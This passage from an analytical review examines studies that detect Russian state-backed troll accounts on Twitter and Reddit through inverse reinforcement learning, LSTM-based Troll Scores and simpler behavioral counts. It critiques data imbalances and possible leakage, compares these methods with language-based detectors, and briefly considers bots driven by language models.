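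Ezzeddine and colleagues studied the same accounts. They recorded which of the eleven observable state-action pairs each account had ever shown, and found three clusters. They describe the accounts in the largest cluster, which contained 75% of the trolls, as tweeting or staying silent whatever feedback they receive. They considered this consistent with the 2020 conclusion.

However, the same cluster contained 49.5% of the ordinary users, so this behavior is not specific to trolls. The clusters are also based on whether an account ever did something, not how often. An account that tweeted once after a retweet is treated the same as one that did so a thousand times, so the clusters cannot show whether feedback made tweeting more or less likely.

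In the same paper, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that a classifier given both actions and feedback did much better than one given actions alone, and suggested that trolls might react to feedback differently from other people. This does not mean that trolls fail to react to it. The better accuracy also does not prove that they react differently, because a classifier can also learn from how much feedback accounts receive.

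### From behavior to motive

Even if trolls did post at the same rate whatever the response, the people behind the accounts could still have cared about it. The 2018 US indictment suggests that the IRA cared a great deal. According to the charges quoted by WTVR (2018), a Virginia television station, the defendants tracked the size of their American audiences, changes in that size, and the types of engagement their posts received. KCUR (2018), a public radio station in Kansas City, reports that they also collected figures on certain individual posts and group pages.

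These allegations concern the organization's social media work in general and do not show how each Twitter account behaved, but they are consistent with a steady stream of tweets. Staff might post on a fixed schedule while their managers review the results and change the topics or wording. The model would not detect such changes because it leaves out both content and the time between posts.

The idea that ordinary users care more about esteem has a similar weakness. It rests on their higher RT weight, which Luceri and colleagues interpret as a reward for being retweeted. But Cao and colleagues showed that the same policy is compatible with many ways of dividing rewards between an action and the state that follows it, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them.

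The linear model gives RT a higher weight for ordinary users than for trolls, and this difference may help to identify trolls. But concluding that ordinary users want approval more than trolls do would require independent evidence that this additive model describes how people value retweets.

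## Do the results hold up in later studies and against simpler methods?

Luceri and colleagues named two main limits of their study. It covered a small set of accounts from one operation around one election, and trolls could change their behavior to avoid detection. They expected the method to work on other platforms and on trolls from other countries. Testing this would require accounts that a platform or government had identified as trolls, ordinary users from the same country who discussed the same topics, and a record of how other people responded to both groups. Twitter had begun to release archives of state-backed accounts, but these contained only those accounts' own posts.

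### A network that reads sequences

Ezzeddine and colleagues returned to the accounts from the 2020 study with a different method. They skipped the rewards and trained a neural network directly on the state-action pairs. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The method has three stages:

1. Cut each account's record into windows of equal length, and train the network to tell trolls' windows from ordinary users' windows.
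2. Slide a window of 200 steps along an account's record, one step at a time, and let the network label each position. The share of positions labeled as a troll's is the account's Troll Score, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. Flag the account if its score is above a cutoff chosen on the training accounts.

The network classified single windows with an AUC of about 99%, even when a window had only 50 steps. For whole accounts, the AUC was 90.5%.

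The window result may overstate the network's performance. The average troll supplied 190 windows of 50 steps, and Ezzeddine and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of an account's windows on the same side of the split between training and testing. If they did not, the network could have done well partly by recognizing accounts it had already seen. The Troll Scores they describe may also include accounts on which the network had trained. No ordinary user scored above 0.2, and about 90% of trolls scored above 0.5, so a cutoff between those values would have flagged no ordinary users. Yet in the test, about a tenth of the flagged accounts belonged to ordinary users.

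### Behavior compared with text

Ezzeddine and colleagues compared the Troll Score with the 2020 method and with two detectors that use language. One, by Addawood and colleagues, looks for 49 linguistic markers of deception. The other, by Im and colleagues, combines word use with profile details and activity counts.

They also tried all four on a second set of accounts, from discussions of the 2020 US election. This set had 400 randomly chosen ordinary users and 145 accounts that Twitter had tied to state-linked operations, mostly from Iran, Cuba and Uganda.

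| Method | AUC, 2016 data | Accuracy, 2016 data | AUC, 2020 data | Accuracy, 2020 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll Score | 90.5% | 90.6% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| IRL | 89.1% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Addawood and colleagues | 99.8% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Im and colleagues | 99.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 91.5% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues attribute the 81.8% AUC to the Troll Score in their text but to IRL in their table. The table is probably right, because they report an AUC of 80% for the Troll Score in their introduction. With only 145 state-linked accounts, chance could shift these AUCs by four or five percentage points, so the ranking of the two behavioral methods on the 2020 data is weak evidence that one is better.

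The AUCs probably also understate how well the Troll Score did. Ezzeddine and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each possible cutoff. The AUC at a single cutoff is the average of the share of trolls caught and the share of ordinary users cleared, and it is usually lower than the AUC of the full range of scores. Luceri and colleagues reported shares of 79.5% and 83.2% for IRL, which average about 81%, so their AUC of 89.1% must come from the full range. Plain accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the Troll Score led on it by 7.6 points on the 2016 data and 3.9 points on the 2020 data.

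The 79.5% is also lower than the 85.0% that Ezzeddine and colleagues list for the same method, and they do not explain the difference. With the original figures, trolls would make up about 45% of the accounts flagged in the filtered data, slightly less than the earlier estimate of 48%.

Both language-based detectors performed far better on both sets of accounts. Ezzeddine and colleagues suggest that these detectors picked up mistakes typical of people writing in a second language. Subject matter could also explain the 2016 result, since ordinary users entered that collection by tweeting about the election and trolls did not have to. The language-based detectors still did very well on the 2020 data, where both groups came from one collection of election tweets.

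### An imbalance in the feedback

The behavioral results on the 2016 data have a possible flaw, which shows up in the number of windows that Ezzeddine and colleagues obtained. They cut the records into windows of 50 steps twice, first using all state-action pairs and then using only the tweets, retweets and replies. The difference between the two counts shows how many steps were silent, and each silent step is a piece of feedback that the account did not answer. The last two rows of this table are the report's own calculation:

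| | Trolls | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Windows using all steps | 64,984 | 102,101 |
| Windows using actions only | 7,709 | 93,721 |
| Share of steps with an action | 12% | 92% |
| Share of steps that are feedback met with silence | 88% | 8% |

In an average window of 50 steps, a troll was silent for 44 and an ordinary user for 4. A program could separate most windows by counting the silent steps, without learning anything about the order of events or what each account found rewarding. Simpler classifiers, including logistic regression and AdaBoost, reached AUCs of 92% or more on longer windows.

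The imbalance may exist because many people shared the trolls' posts and the trolls did not respond. A post that a thousand people retweet adds a thousand steps to the record, and hardly anyone would react to each retweet. The imbalance would then be real, but it would mainly measure popularity. A few very successful trolls could also produce it, since the calculation counts steps rather than accounts.

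Alternatively, the data may have captured feedback differently for trolls and ordinary users, since the researchers who built the collection searched for the two groups in different ways. If the collection included most retweets of trolls' posts but missed many retweets of ordinary users' posts, a classifier could succeed by detecting how the researchers had gathered each record. Such a classifier would not work on data that a platform had collected in the same way for everyone.

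The published figures are not enough to tell which reading is right. The 2020 data allow a partial check, because both groups came from the same collection. In that data, records averaged about 620 steps for both state-linked accounts and ordinary users, whereas in 2016 the trolls' records were nearly four times as long as the ordinary users'. Both behavioral methods did worse on the 2020 data, as would be expected if they had relied on the difference in length. But the 2020 accounts also came from different operations, and Ezzeddine and colleagues could see only their election-related activity, so the drop may have other causes.

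The size of the imbalance is also uncertain. The window counts imply about 385,000 actions by trolls and 4.7 million by ordinary users, but Ezzeddine and colleagues report only 246,000 and 1.2 million tweets. If those lower totals covered every action, the gap would be much smaller, with silence making up about 92% of the trolls' steps and 76% of the ordinary users'.

This matters for their finding that feedback is essential. When they trained the network on actions alone, the AUC for windows fell from about 99% to about 82%. But removing the feedback also removed the silent steps, which could explain much of the drop. They could have tested whether trolls react differently to feedback by comparing them with ordinary users who had received similar amounts.

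The network trained on actions alone also labeled almost no windows as a troll's. About 92% of those windows came from ordinary users, so labeling every window as an ordinary user's would have given the same 92% accuracy. The AUC of 82% shows that the actions did contain useful information, and the network might have made better use of it with a lower cutoff for labeling a window as a troll's.

### Trolls on Reddit

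Schneider and colleagues tested behavioral detection on another platform, Reddit, which had named 944 suspected IRA accounts. Most of these had no visible activity, and only 99 had enough to study. To control for the length of the records, the researchers paired every troll in each of 25 runs with an ordinary user whose record was about as long.

They described each account by its policy, which covered six actions in each of twelve states. The actions included starting a thread, commenting on a thread's opening post, replying to another comment and waiting for a reply. They estimated the policy in three ways. The simplest was counting how often the account took each action in each state. The second was calculating the policy from rewards estimated with deep IRL. The third was imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer easily tell its behavior from the account's.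 For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the posts.

They measured success by macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of accounts given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of accounts deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users. It is not comparable with an AUC.

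| Input to the classifier | First 3 steps | First 50 steps | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | 91.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Deep IRL | 88.9% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Imitation learning | 88.9% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Text | 74.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

On this evidence, IRL is no more accurate than simple counting. The differences between the three behavioral methods on full records could be due to chance, but IRL never scored higher than the frequencies, and it took much more work. Its results also depended on its settings. In one series of trials, the score rose from 89.3% after 500 rounds of training to 93.2% after 1,500. The 2020 study does not report how many rounds it used.

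An even simpler method did about as well on short records. It used only three kinds of action and the rough length of the gaps between them, and scored 89.8% on the first ten actions, compared with 89.6% for deep IRL in the same test.

However, Schneider and colleagues' classifier used the policies that IRL produced, whereas Luceri and colleagues' used the rewards. The rewards reflect how other people respond to an account, so they might contain information that a policy lacks. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Ezzeddine and colleagues compared the 2020 rewards with simple counts from the same Twitter accounts. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether IRL was necessary.

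Counting probably works because most of the trolls behaved simply. Schneider and colleagues found that 81 of the 99 trolls mainly started threads or commented on opening posts, and hardly ever replied to other people's comments. This matches the Twitter data, where few of the frequent repliers were trolls. The finding that these trolls seldom joined conversations therefore holds on two platforms and doesn't depend on estimating their motives. The groups also differed in timing, which the 2020 model leaves out. About 25% of the trolls' actions came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 13% for ordinary users.

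Behavioral data also worked better than text here, whereas text worked better on Twitter. The two studies used different text classifiers, so it is hard to tell whether the platform or the method explains the reversal. The behavioral data also depended partly on content, because a language model classified whether each reply agreed with the comment it answered.

The Reddit test also has weaknesses. Schneider and colleagues matched accounts on length but not on the communities they used, and they took the ordinary users from a sample built for another study. Their classifiers consistently missed three troll accounts, whose posts showed no clear sign of state influence. Reddit may have listed those accounts by mistake, or their owners may have kept them for personal use. In simulations, detection weakened as more of an account's record looked like an ordinary user's.

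### Describing behavior without detecting trolls

Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IRL to describe the behavior of Twitter accounts that posted slogans such as #istandwithputin after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They used the linear method and code from the 2020 study, but divided replies into supportive and opposing ones. Of the 1,054 accounts active enough to analyze, 642 had a score from the bot detector Botometer, which classified about 11% as bots.

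Geissler and Feuerriegel's estimated rewards were highest after someone had retweeted the account. In the 2020 study, trolls had a lower weight for being retweeted than ordinary users did. These results do not contradict each other, because Geissler and Feuerriegel had no ordinary users for comparison, and posting a pro-Russian slogan does not make someone a state-backed troll.

They also found that humans had higher rewards after opposing replies and bots after supportive ones, and concluded that humans tend to engage in critical discussion. The linear equation does not support this conclusion, because a higher weight for opposing replies raises the reward for staying silent as much as the reward for answering. The comparison also included only about 70 bots.

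Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies. They sorted 662 Reddit users into five types, including 124 "Disagreers", who often posted disagreeing replies and seldom waited for an answer. These users were common in communities about news and politics and absent from those about memes and Minecraft. Followers of soccer and of the video game League of Legends behaved alike despite discussing different things. This is a reasonable use of IRL because it describes what people do without claiming to explain why. Yuan and colleagues caution that the method can give biased estimates unless it has a lot of data, and this is also a concern for the short records in the 2020 study.

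### Accounts that write with language models

In the Troll Score paper, Ezzeddine, Luceri and their colleagues argue that behavioral detection will become more valuable as language models improve. These models can correct the language mistakes that may have given Russian trolls away, but the researchers consider behavior and incentives much harder to imitate.

The first half of this argument is sound, because better writing cannot help trolls evade a detector that doesn't use the text of their posts. The second half is an assumption they did not test. Software that writes posts can also control when an account posts, retweets or replies. If trolls rarely replied because good replies took staff too much time, language models could let them reply more often.

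No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the IRL method or the Troll Score to accounts run by language models. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added campaigns written by language models to real data from Telegram, a messaging platform, and found that standard ways of spotting coordination, including some based on timing, could fail. They looked for groups of channels working together, so their results are little evidence of how well one account can be judged by its behavior.

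The closest test of single accounts is *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which combined profile details, sequences of actions and estimates of whether a language model had written the tweets. It used two sets of bots driven by language models, one found on Twitter and one from a simulation. On the Twitter bots, action sequences alone gave an F1 of 87.4%, slightly better than the 83.5% for tweets alone. On the simulated bots, action sequences gave only 44.7%, compared with 79.5% for tweets. Profile details alone did better than either, at 98.5% on the Twitter bots and 99.0% on the simulated ones.

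These results do not support a general rule that behavior is harder to fake than text. They are also not a fair test of the 2020 method, because the researchers reduced each sequence of actions to two measures of its repetitiveness and left out feedback from other users. Neither set of bots was a sample of state-backed trolls.
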